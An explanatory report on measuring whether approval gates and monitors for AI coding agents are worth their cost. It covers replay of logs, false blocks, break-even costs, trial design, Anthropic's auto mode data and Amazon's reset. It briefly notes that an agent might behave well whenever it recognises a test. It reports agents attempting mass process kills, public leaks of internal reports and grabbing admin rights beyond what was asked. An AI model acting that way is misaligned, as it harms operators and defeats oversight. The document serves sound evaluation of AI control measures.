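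Treating refusals as stops led to the wrong decision on both gates when the researchers took the estimates at face value. They accepted gate 1 because its estimated harm was just under the limit, and rejected gate 2 because its estimated task success was 33%. The success estimate was too low because it counted as failures the sessions in which the agent would have recovered and finished. Deleting the refused actions led to the right decisions but overestimated the harm for both gates.

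The reruns needed 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% of the number needed to test both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. That comparison overstates the saving, because a smaller live test would also have been enough. The researchers calculated that a live test with a 90% chance of reaching both decisions would have taken about twice as many calls as the reruns. The reruns also required a log, which took another 102,779 calls to produce. A company without a log would have needed about half as many calls to test the two gates live as to produce the log and do the reruns. Replay makes more sense when the log is a by-product of ordinary work, or when the company wants to compare many gates.

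The agents in these experiments came from one family of models and weren't trying to evade oversight. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make both the log and the reruns look too good.

### When a restored session differs from a live one

A rerun is informative only if the restored session behaves as the original would have. In all four comparisons between reruns and live retry gates, live harm was higher by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The 90% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero for gates 1 and 2, so the reruns probably underestimated harm a little. This didn't affect either decision, but it could have if a gate had been close to the limit.

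An error in restoring sessions can make a decision impossible, no matter how many reruns the company does. Suppose 40% of sessions have an unknown outcome after a refusal, and total harm is estimated at 22% from the reruns, against a limit of 25%. If restored sessions could understate the harm in that group by 7.5 percentage points, the true total could be 3 points higher (40% of 7.5) and reach the limit.

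A placebo rerun can reveal such errors. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which investigates why agents fail, restores the state before a chosen step and tries a replacement action, then restores the same state and reruns the agent's original action. Any change that also appears in the second run comes from chance or the restart, not the replacement. An evaluator could check a gate evaluation in the same way by restoring some of the interrupted sessions, allowing the action the gate would have refused, and comparing the resulting harm rate with the one in the log.

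The evaluator also needs to know which steps of a session run live during a rerun instead of replaying recorded results. With the tool described in *Chronicle* (2026), a developer can replay some steps and run the others again. If the developer forgets to mark a step whose result can vary, such as a call that reads the current time, that step runs live and the tool's check misses it. The 7,200-session study compared only the sandbox's files with the originals. Copying files would not be enough for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the rerun would also need stand-ins for the outside services.

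Shared workspaces cause a similar problem. In another experiment in *agent-risk*, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, then a second agent took over its workspace. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 relays. When it worked alone on the same tasks in a clean workspace, without the first agent's changes to read, the rate was 17.8%. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's finished workspace, the rate was about 11.8%.

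The clean test overestimated harm here, but it could just as easily underestimate it in another setting. Combining separate results for the two agents is also unreliable. Both broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, more than four times the 2% we would get by multiplying their individual rates. A company whose agents share files or a budget should therefore save the shared state and log which agents worked in the same session.

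### What to start recording now

Most of this evidence is easy to collect while a session runs and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later. An organisation that expects to introduce or tighten a gate within the next year should start recording the following:

| Record | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Every proposed action and its risk score, including actions that went ahead | To find where a new gate would first act |
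| The time of each harm, or enough detail to work it out | To separate harm before a stop from harm after it |
| Tokens and calls used at each step | To calculate the cost of work done before a stop |
| Model version, settings, random seeds and the way the model is run | To check that nothing else has changed |
| What the agent was told about gates and monitoring | To check that it could not anticipate the new gate |
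| Saved states before risky actions | To rerun sessions after a refusal |

If the organisation has no risk scores yet, it can run the proposed gate on live requests without blocking any. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes such a setting for its agent platform. The system evaluates every request against the proposed rule and counts the decisions the rule would have changed. AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks, then checking a sample of high, middling and low scores by hand before choosing a threshold.

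If the count of requests the rule would have blocked stays at zero, the rule wouldn't block current traffic. A higher count is harder to interpret when one session contains several of these requests, because the agent might never have made the later ones if the rule had refused the first. The evaluator should therefore group these requests by session and treat only the first in each session as a reliable prediction of what the gate would do.

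Saved states take up the most space, but the organisation doesn't need one for every step. It needs them only before actions that score higher than every earlier action in the session, because a gate with a fixed threshold can make its first refusal only at such an action. If all the thresholds being considered are above 0.5, the four-action session needs just one saved state, immediately before the third action. With this rule, the researchers could have estimated harm from 6,332 of their 16,456 saved states, reducing storage from 441 to 173 gigabytes. Saved states and detailed logs can also contain users' private data, so the organisation has to decide who may restore a session and when to delete it.

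## Measuring what a gate costs

Whether a gate is worth keeping depends on how much it hinders useful work as well as how much harm it prevents. The gate's log records part of this hindrance, such as refusals and waiting times, but not the hour a programmer lost after a wrong refusal or the task nobody started because the gate would have blocked or delayed it.

### Five costs

| Cost | What to measure | How it can look too small |
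|---|---|---|
| False blocks | Share of harmless requests refused, and the work lost each time | The test has too few harmless requests, or only easy ones |
| Added delay | Extra time from the start of a task to its end | The average leaves out requests that expired |
| Reviewers' hours | Time spent on requests and on getting back to other work | The log counts only the time a request is open |
| Abandoned tasks | Tasks that people start but don't finish, or never start | The evaluator times only finished tasks |
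| Switching the gate off | Share of risky actions taken with the gate off | The people whom the gate slows most drop out of the data |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes measures for most of these costs as part of a design for controlling agents inside companies, but reports no results from a live system. Its "false-deny rate" is the share of refused actions that the gate should have allowed, whereas the false-block rate is the share of all harmless requests that the gate refuses. The same gate can score 96% on the first and 2% on the second, as an example below shows, so anyone comparing two products needs to check which denominator each one uses.

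A test that finds no false blocks means little unless it included many harmless requests. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that refused none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 of the same 50 at maximum security. Even with no refusals in 50, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as 7%. *BACGUARD* (2026), which protects web applications against unauthorised access, refused none of 1,732 simulated harmless requests, so its upper bound is 0.22%. Simulated requests can also be too easy. In the BACGUARD study, a real browser reached parts of the application that the simulated requests had missed.

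False blocks add up over a long session. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, an agent with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. At 8.5%, the rate of the quick check alone, a false block is almost certain. Anthropic points out that with a stopping gate, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

Tallam recommends reporting delay as a fraction of the time the action would take without the check, including the model's thinking and the tool's response. A two-second check adds 1% to a 200-second test run, but it makes a half-second command take five times as long. Delay also matters less when people have something else to do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four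 sessions open at once. He may lose almost no time if one of them is held for ten minutes, whereas a colleague who watches a single agent could lose the full ten minutes.

Reviewers' hours depend on the escalation rate, the share of actions that go to a person. Before auto mode, the same engineer built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a human. At that rate, 10,000 actions produce 1,000 requests, or more than eight hours of work at 30 seconds each. Tallam would set a target range for the escalation rate instead of minimising it. A rate below the range suggests that consequential actions are going ahead without review, and a rate above it exhausts the reviewers.

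To count abandoned tasks, the evaluator needs a record of every task that people started. If a gate makes the hardest tasks impossible, the average completion time will fall because it no longer includes those tasks. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that restricts which data an agent's actions may use. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it.

Some gates also make new work possible. A bank might refuse to let an agent access customer accounts unless a gate controls it. Tallam therefore proposes measuring "deployment enablement", the share of planned uses that an organisation can run under its own rules, and argues that good controls raise the total useful work. This is plausible for regulated companies, but the comparison should include running the agent with narrower permissions, which might allow the same work without the gate.

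Teams that switch the gate off lose its protection, and this also distorts the other measurements. Suppose 10 of a company's 60 teams suffer half of all false blocks and switch the gate off. The number of false blocks halves, although the gate is no better. The evaluator should keep those teams in the comparison and count any harm they suffer. The evaluator should also record why people change modes. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure to check each action by hand, which makes his review stricter.

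### The cost per harm prevented

Suppose 10,000 actions reach a gate and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8 | 200 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,790 |

The gate makes 25 false blocks for every catch, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes. Whether to keep it also depends on what each catch saves. Twenty-five short interruptions are worth accepting to protect a customer database, but they are too many to protect a scratch file.

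To compare the two sides, the evaluator puts a price on each. These are invented values for the example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of actions that are harmful | 0.1% |
| c | Catch rate | 80% |
| e | Share of catches that prevent the harm | 75% |
| f | False-block rate | 2% |
| B | Cost of one false block (10 minutes at $90 an hour) | $15 |
| R | Cost of checking one action (6 seconds at $90 an hour) | $0.15 |

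The factor e accounts for refusals that come too late, don't hold, or send the agent to another route. Here, 8 catches prevent 6 harms. The false blocks cost $3,000 and the checking costs $1,500, so the gate costs $4,500 in total, or $750 per harm prevented.

The company should keep the gate if the loss from one harm, L, is greater than that. For each action that reaches the gate, the condition is:

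**h × c × e × L > (1 − h) × f × B + R**

The left side is the expected loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the expected cost. A fixed cost, such as a software licence, is divided by the number of actions and added to the right side. Coverage determines how much the gate achieves in total, but it doesn't appear here because an action that bypasses the gate adds nothing to either side.

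Because harmful actions are rare, the condition is roughly:

**h > (f × B + R) / (c × e × L)**

If a harm costs $10,000, the gate breaks even when about one action in 13,000 is harmful. If a harm costs $500, the gate loses money even at the example's rate of one in 1,000.

The harm rate is usually the least certain of these numbers, and it strongly affects the result. If only one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same gate would cost $7,500 per harm prevented. An evaluator who knows of only a few incidents should therefore report a range. The cost per harm prevented is useful even when nobody can agree on a price for the harm, such as an injury to a patient, because the people responsible can decide whether they would pay that much to prevent one. They may also reasonably keep a gate that fails the test on average if a single harm could ruin the organisation.

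### The cost of one more catch

An average can hide a bad trade at the margin. Anthropic's published rates for auto mode show this if we apply them to the same 10,000 actions:

| Version | Catches | False blocks | False blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 9.3 | 849 | 91 |
| Both checks | 8.3 | 40 | 5 |

Using the quick check alone gains one catch and adds about 809 false blocks, so each extra catch costs almost 800 false blocks, far more than the average of 91. That could still be worthwhile. If a false block costs ten cents' worth of computing for a retry, the extra catch costs about $80. If it interrupts a person for ten minutes, the extra catch costs almost $12,000. (With only 52 cases behind the catch rates, all of these figures are rough.)

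The same calculation applies to adding a human reviewer behind an automated one. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, the testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000 and the costs above, a reviewer who did no better than those testers would cost about $26,000 for each extra harmful action caught, before counting false blocks. A company could reduce this cost by sending only a few high-stakes actions to a person.

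### Did auto mode raise output?

Anthropic has published two figures on what programmers gain when auto mode replaces permission prompts. It reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

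The second figure follows almost directly from the design, since auto mode exists to remove prompts. It also doesn't show how much time people save. Suppose a prompt used to appear every four minutes and took ten seconds to answer. Prompts took up about 4% of the programmer's time, and making them nine times rarer would save most of that. The gain would be much larger for someone who left an agent running overnight when it would otherwise have stopped at the first prompt.

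The 25% figure is closer to measuring useful output, but Anthropic doesn't say which users it compared or over what period. Before August 2026, users had to opt in to auto mode. Those who did may already have been writing more code or may have had a big project coming up.

This kind of selection can produce large differences. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers note that developers tend to adopt a new tool during a busy spell, so they compared each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. Using the earlier year also avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI tools.

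As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. In the first week after adoption, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 137% for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and by 413% for Docker, which packages software to run on different machines. Most of the increase disappeared within weeks, leaving a difference of 14% for GitHub Pro, which they interpret as no long-run effect, and 23% for Docker.

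The 25% gap is weak evidence that auto mode caused the increase, because Anthropic stated no comparison method and a careful comparison still left a 23% gap for Docker, a tool without AI. The Docker gap may reflect a real gain in productivity, and it was measured in commits rather than pull requests. Anthropic could strengthen its claim by publishing how many pull requests the adopters and the comparison group made in the months before adoption, and by leaving out the first few weeks afterwards.

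### Choosing a measure of output

Even if auto mode caused 25% more pull requests, users may not have received 25% more software. Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages, from writing code to releasing a finished version. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The first column of figures adds up the effects of three generations of AI tools, and the second covers Claude Code alone.

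| Output | All three generations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +1,630% | +981% |
| Commits | +180% | +199% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +146% |
| Projects worked on | +50% | +49% |
| Releases | +30% | +29% |

The researchers think this happens because people still have to review the code and decide what to release, so extra code piles up awaiting review. The pattern continues after release. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

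For Claude Code, releases rose by only a fifth as much as pull requests. At that ratio, 25% more pull requests would mean 5% more releases. The researchers' mathematical model gives about 11%, because in the model releases keep up better with small increases in pull requests than with large ones. Both figures are well below 25%, though neither is a forecast for auto mode.

If agents already produce more code than people can review, a gate that slows the writing of code may hardly delay releases, although it would reduce the number of lines and commits. A gate immediately before release has no later queue to absorb its delay, so it holds up the release itself. An evaluator who counted commits would overestimate how much the first gate delays releases and could miss the second gate's effect entirely.

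Late measures can be hard to use because events such as releases are rare. The Claude Code estimate for releases is based on 2,800 developers, compared with more than 17,000 for commits. The study also covers only public projects and doesn't directly measure software quality. A company with few releases should use the latest stage that has enough events to detect a change, and report an earlier stage alongside it.

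### Mixed results from adding rules

Adding rules doesn't always reduce the amount of useful work. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, gave AI agents written procedures for simulated healthcare administration. In one set of 25 tasks, the agent prepared requests for an insurer's approval of a treatment. Each version attempted every task once, using the same model:

| Instructions | Tasks completed | 95% confidence interval |
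|---|---|---|
| No added procedure | 24% | 12% to 43% |
| General procedure | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| Procedure with a checklist for each case | 68% | 48% to 83% |

The checklist described what a complete piece of work had to contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. Removing the case-specific facts lowered success to 48%, so some of the gain over the general procedure probably came from other changes to the instructions. Including the facts turned seven failures into successes and two successes into failures, which could be chance. The researchers had also refined the facts using failures on the same 25 tasks. They froze the facts before the final run, but new tasks would be a better test.

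The order reversed in care management, where the general procedure completed 56% of tasks and the case-specific version 40%, although the two runs used different simulated patients. Long procedures may also lower the performance of weaker models. One smaller model completed 2 of 20 tasks without a procedure, 1 with the full procedure, and 4 with a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. These numbers are too small to rank the versions, but they are a reason to test a short rule first.

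The study showed that the wording of a procedure can affect how many tasks are completed. It didn't measure prevented harm, and none of its tests included a human-approval gate, so it can't show whether a gate is worth having.

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measured both harm and useful work, but in a simulation. Agents traded with each other, and a formula estimated the probability that each interaction was harmful. The strict rules included a tax, random audits, and a "circuit breaker" that froze agents whose recent interactions looked too harmful. The average probability of harm over accepted interactions, which the paper calls toxicity, was 0.300 both without rules and under the strict rules, but welfare, measured by the agents' payoffs, was 40% lower under the strict rules.

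But the two scenarios differed in more than their rules. Two of the five agents in the first behaved badly, compared with four of the seven in the second, where harmful interactions also did more damage. The strict rules might have prevented a rise in toxicity that the worse agents would otherwise have caused.

A fairer test varied one rule at a time within the strict scenario:

| Toxicity level that triggers a freeze | Toxicity | Welfare |
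|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |

Lowering the trigger from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. Lowering it below 0.35 increased toxicity and reduced welfare further. The tax was a poor rule at every level. Raising it from zero to 30% nearly halved welfare and slightly increased toxicity.

Both outcome measures can mislead. Toxicity is an average, and strict rules also reduced the number of interactions, so total harm could have fallen while the average stayed the same. Welfare leaves out harm to others unless the researchers deduct it from the agents' payoffs. When they deducted all of it, welfare fell from 262 to −68 with no change in toxicity, largely because the payoffs now included losses that outsiders had been bearing. A company that counts only its own losses when it sets L also leaves out harm to others, and will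 drop gates that protect its customers.

The agents in these tests followed fixed strategies and did not respond to penalties, so the simulation could not show deterrence. In a companion simulation, combining an adaptive rule for accepting interactions with charges for harm reduced toxicity by 34% and raised welfare.

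## Comparing outcomes with and without the gate in real use

The break-even formula multiplies several estimates, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. Comparing harm in real use with and without the gate measures the combined effect directly, including the effect of workarounds nobody thought to test. But the people and periods with a gate usually differ from those without one in other ways too.

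### Five ways to make the comparison

The table lists five designs from strongest to weakest, applied to the invented company with 60 software teams.

| Design | What the company does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chooses 30 teams by lot to have the gate | One team's gate doesn't affect another team's incidents |
| Staggered introduction in random order | Adds the gate to 10 more teams each month, in an order chosen by lot | The same, and teams still waiting don't change their behaviour in advance |
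| Difference-in-differences | Compares the change in teams with the gate to the change in other teams | Without the gate, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Interrupted time series | Compares incidents after the gate with the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time |
| Before-and-after | Compares the average before the gate with the average after it | The rate would have stayed the same |

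Randomly assigning the gate gives the strongest comparison because any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The comparison can still mislead if harm moves between the groups, for example when teams with the gate pass risky jobs to teams without it. Incidents then fall in one group and rise in the other, so the gate appears to prevent harm that it only moved to the other group.

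A staggered introduction suits a company that has already decided to give every team the gate. Most sessions with the gate then come from the later months, so the company has to compare teams with and without the gate in the same month. Otherwise, the benefit of a better model released in the fourth month would look like an effect of the gate.

Difference-in-differences is useful when a manager has chosen which teams get the gate. Suppose incidents per 10,000 sessions fall from 12 to 6 in the teams with the gate and from 10 to 8 in the others. The estimated effect is a fall of four, not six, because the rate would probably have fallen by two anyway. If both rates would instead have fallen by the same percentage without the gate, the estimate is 3.6. The company can check whether the two groups' incident rates moved together in the months before the gate, although this doesn't prove that they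 would have continued to do so. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban used this kind of comparison, with Austria and France.

Without a comparison group, the company can only compare results with its own history. Suppose monthly incidents fell steadily from 24 to 13 in the year before the gate and kept falling at the same pace, from 12 to 7, in the six months after it. A before-and-after comparison would show a 49% drop, from an average of 18.5 to 9.5, while an interrupted time series would correctly show no effect because it accounts for the earlier trend.

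### How many sessions a trial needs

Even a randomised trial can fail to detect a useful gate if the harm is rare. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a real effect of a given size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of sessions with harm in the two groups, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly:

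**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

| Harm without the gate | Harm with the gate | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 2.4% | 425 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |

How long the trial must run depends on the number of harms, not the number of sessions. To detect a halving of any rare harm, it has to run until about 47 harms would be expected in the group without the gate. If the invented company has four incidents in six months across all 60 teams, the 30 teams without the gate would have two in that time, so the trial would take almost 12 years.

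The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but the company assigns whole teams to each group. Some teams do riskier work than others, and chance could put most of the risky ones in the same group. If the teams' underlying incident rates have a standard deviation as large as their mean, detecting a halving of the incident rate requires more than 40 teams per group, however many sessions each team runs. Pairing teams with similar records and randomly choosing which team in each pair gets the gate reduces this problem.

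A company this size by itself therefore can't measure the gate's effect on its rarest harms. It could pool data with other companies or rely on a vendor that has data from millions of sessions. Otherwise, it needs to measure an outcome that occurs more often.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that could have caused the harm but didn't, such as an agent deleting customer data that staff restored from a backup within an hour. If the harm occurs in one session in 10,000 and near-misses are 20 times as common, detecting a halving of near-misses takes about 23,500 sessions per group, compared with 470,000 to detect a halving of the harm.

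Near-misses can be used to estimate a gate's effect on harms only if the gate reduces both in the same proportion. A gate might stop many careless deletions in backed-up folders but miss the rare command that also destroys the backups. Near-misses could then fall from 200 to 100 while harms stay at 10. The evaluator should check whether near-misses and harms have risen and fallen together in the past, and whether they have the same causes.

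Counts can also change because people record events differently. Staff may report more near-misses after a safety campaign, or fewer if every report means an hour of paperwork. The gate's own refusals are an especially misleading measure, since teams without the gate have none. The company should therefore identify near-misses from database logs, using the same method for both groups.

Anthropic describes three internal actions that it says auto mode prevented. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. In another, an agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In the third, an agent chose full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. These cases are good evidence that agents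 attempt seriously harmful actions and that the classifier can catch some of them. They don't show that harm fell, because Anthropic doesn't say how many similar actions got through or how many a person would have refused.

### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Besides running an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic has compared outcomes in ordinary use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, limited to users who had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

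Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested. The company doesn't report how many sessions it graded. If it graded 425 in each group, about 27 sessions under manual approval and 10 in auto mode were harmful, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 1.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

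The main weakness is that users chose their own mode, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. For example, the Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode to work on live infrastructure puts his most dangerous sessions into the manual group. If many users do the same, manual approval may look worse than auto mode even if it prevents more harm. Auto-mode sessions can also run longer, which biases the comparison against auto mode by giving the agent more chances to cause harm in each session.

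Flagging could create a gap by itself. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Here is an invented example in which the two modes are equally harmful:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
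| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if long sessions or the classifier's refusals trigger more flags. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or what share of sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Publishing those shares would let readers calculate harmful sessions per 10,000. A random sample of unflagged sessions would show how much harm the pipeline misses in each mode.

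Errors by the grading model matter less if they are equally common in both modes. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a wider gap than Anthropic reported. But the errors may differ between modes. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent may ask the user directly for permission. If the user agrees and the action does harm, the grader may class it as explicitly requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. A user in manual mode who clicks "approve" has also agreed, but Anthropic evidently didn't treat that click as an explicit request. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions with all signs of the mode removed.

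The comparison is therefore modest evidence in favour of auto mode. It agrees with the experiment on paid testers and covers real work, but either the choice of mode or the flagging could produce a gap of this size on its own.

Anthropic's rollout of auto mode offered a better test. On 14 August, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans but remained optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers. Anthropic could measure how much harm changed in each group after that date and compare the two changes. The comparison should include every session on each plan, whatever mode the user chose, because comparing only auto mode sessions would bring back self-selection. The window is short, since the company planned to change the other defaults within about a month, and harm may have been changing differently at large companies anyway. Randomly assigning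 the default for each new account would avoid both problems and still let users switch.

### Amazon's 90-day reset and regression to the mean

Companies often add a gate just after a failure, which makes a before-and-after comparison even less reliable. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Citing Business Insider, NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change in an internal approval tool, use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules,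 and have two people review the change.

Press accounts and Amazon disagree about whether there was also a rule specific to AI. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported that a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this rule as fact. Amazon denies that it "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, gives both versions.

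The reported reset and Amazon's denial can both be true if the extra reviews applied to every change in the critical systems, whether or not anyone had used AI. That wouldn't explain the briefing note, which may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or the Financial Times may have misread it. An outside evaluator would need to see the rule and the approval logs to tell which explanation is right and which changes were subject to the gate.

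The causes of the outages are also in dispute. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. If Amazon is right, a rule requiring sign-off for AI-written code would have prevented none of these outages. NDTV, citing Amazon's internal documents, reports that the 5 March outage was caused by a change that someone deployed without going through the formal approval process. If so, requiring a second reviewer would help only if engineers could no longer bypass the process.

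Even if the reset did nothing, incidents would probably have fallen because of regression to the mean. An unusually bad week is usually partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to be as bad in the weeks that follow. If a company's serious incidents happen at random and average one a week, it will have a week with four or more about once a year, and the weeks after that will still average one. A manager who introduces a rule after the bad week will, on average, see incidents fall by 75% or more, even if nobody follows the rule.

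Chance may explain only part of Amazon's trouble. According to NDTV, Treadwell told staff that the trend had begun in the third quarter of 2025, and several bad months are harder to attribute to chance than one bad week. A fair baseline is therefore the outage rate over a long period, such as the previous year, rather than the week that prompted the reset. Comparing the 335 systems with Amazon's other systems would help rule out company-wide changes, but not regression to the mean if Amazon chose these systems because of their recent outages. Introducing the rules to the 335 systems in random order would have addressed both problems.

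The 5 March outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost in the two outages, so total lost orders over 90 days would depend mostly on whether another outage that large happened. Amazon would learn more by also counting smaller failures. Even then, it could not attribute an improvement to human approval alone, because it was adding automated safeguards at the same time.

No incident figures for Amazon's 90-day reset appear to be public. In a memo to Amazon's engineers about how to measure their work with AI, Terkowitz (2026) says that long-term outcomes can be "difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". The memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, appeared in October, after the reset should have ended. *Amazon Down On Black Friday* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a jump in user complaints in late November, but Amazon hadn't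 confirmed an outage. These complaints are no evidence about the reset either way, because they came on one of the busiest shopping days of the year, months after the temporary rules were due to expire.

### Surveys of external approval for software changes

DORA is a research programme that surveys software organisations. Its *Streamlining change approval* advises against responding to outages with more approvals. It argues that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail and do more damage when they do. DORA's 2019 research found that approval by a senior manager or an outside board was associated with slower delivery, but found no evidence that it was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure.

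In an earlier analysis, *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim similarly found that organisations with external approval delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, while their change fail rate was no different. They call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Their data came from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In a separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either availability or the change fail rate.

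These findings are reasonable evidence that external approval slows work, since waiting for a board takes time, but much weaker evidence that it prevents no failures. Organisations often add approvals because their systems are unstable, as DORA points out. Suppose that unstable companies have a change fail rate of 20% and stable ones 10%, and that only the unstable ones set up boards. If the boards halve the failures, both groups end up at 10%, and a survey finds no correlation even though the boards work. The real effect is unlikely to be that large, but a survey at a single point in time can't rule it out.

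A low refusal rate doesn't show whether a gate works. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by the UK's financial regulator of about a million software changes. Approval boards accepted more than 90% of the major ones, and some firms refused none in 2019. Engineers may have prepared their changes more carefully because they expected a review, or the boards may have approved almost anything.

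A company with a board could learn more by letting a random half of its teams or services skip the board for low-risk changes, then comparing failures, delay and batch size between the two halves. It would have to assign whole teams or services, because a team that still sends some low-risk changes to the board may keep grouping its work around the board's meetings. If DORA is right about batches, the changes that skip the board should be smaller and fail less often.

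### Surgical checklists: a large effect that shrank

Surgical checklists resemble gates and have a longer record of outcome studies. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team stops to confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Two well-known studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced a checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covered eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered nearly every hospital that performed surgery in the province.

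| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Both decreases were statistically significant in the pilot hospitals, but neither was significant in Ontario. The designs were similar, so the weakness of before-and-after comparisons doesn't by itself explain the difference.

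Besides adopting a checklist, each pilot hospital had a local leader and management support, and the researchers told it about the weaknesses they had found there before it started. Staff also knew that researchers were studying their work, which can improve performance by itself. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room didn't account for the fall in complications, but staff without an observer also knew about the study.

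Complications at one hospital fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, a much larger improvement than at the rest. It also had the highest rate at the start, so regression to the mean may have contributed. But the share of its patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which could plausibly explain most of the drop in infections. Complications in the other seven hospitals still fell from about 10% to 7%.

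Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, but didn't require team training. From mid-2010, hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Dr Leape of Harvard doubted those figures. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory but fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of that pattern. Staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. An evaluator who compared actions that went through an AI gate with actions that skipped it would have the same selection problem.

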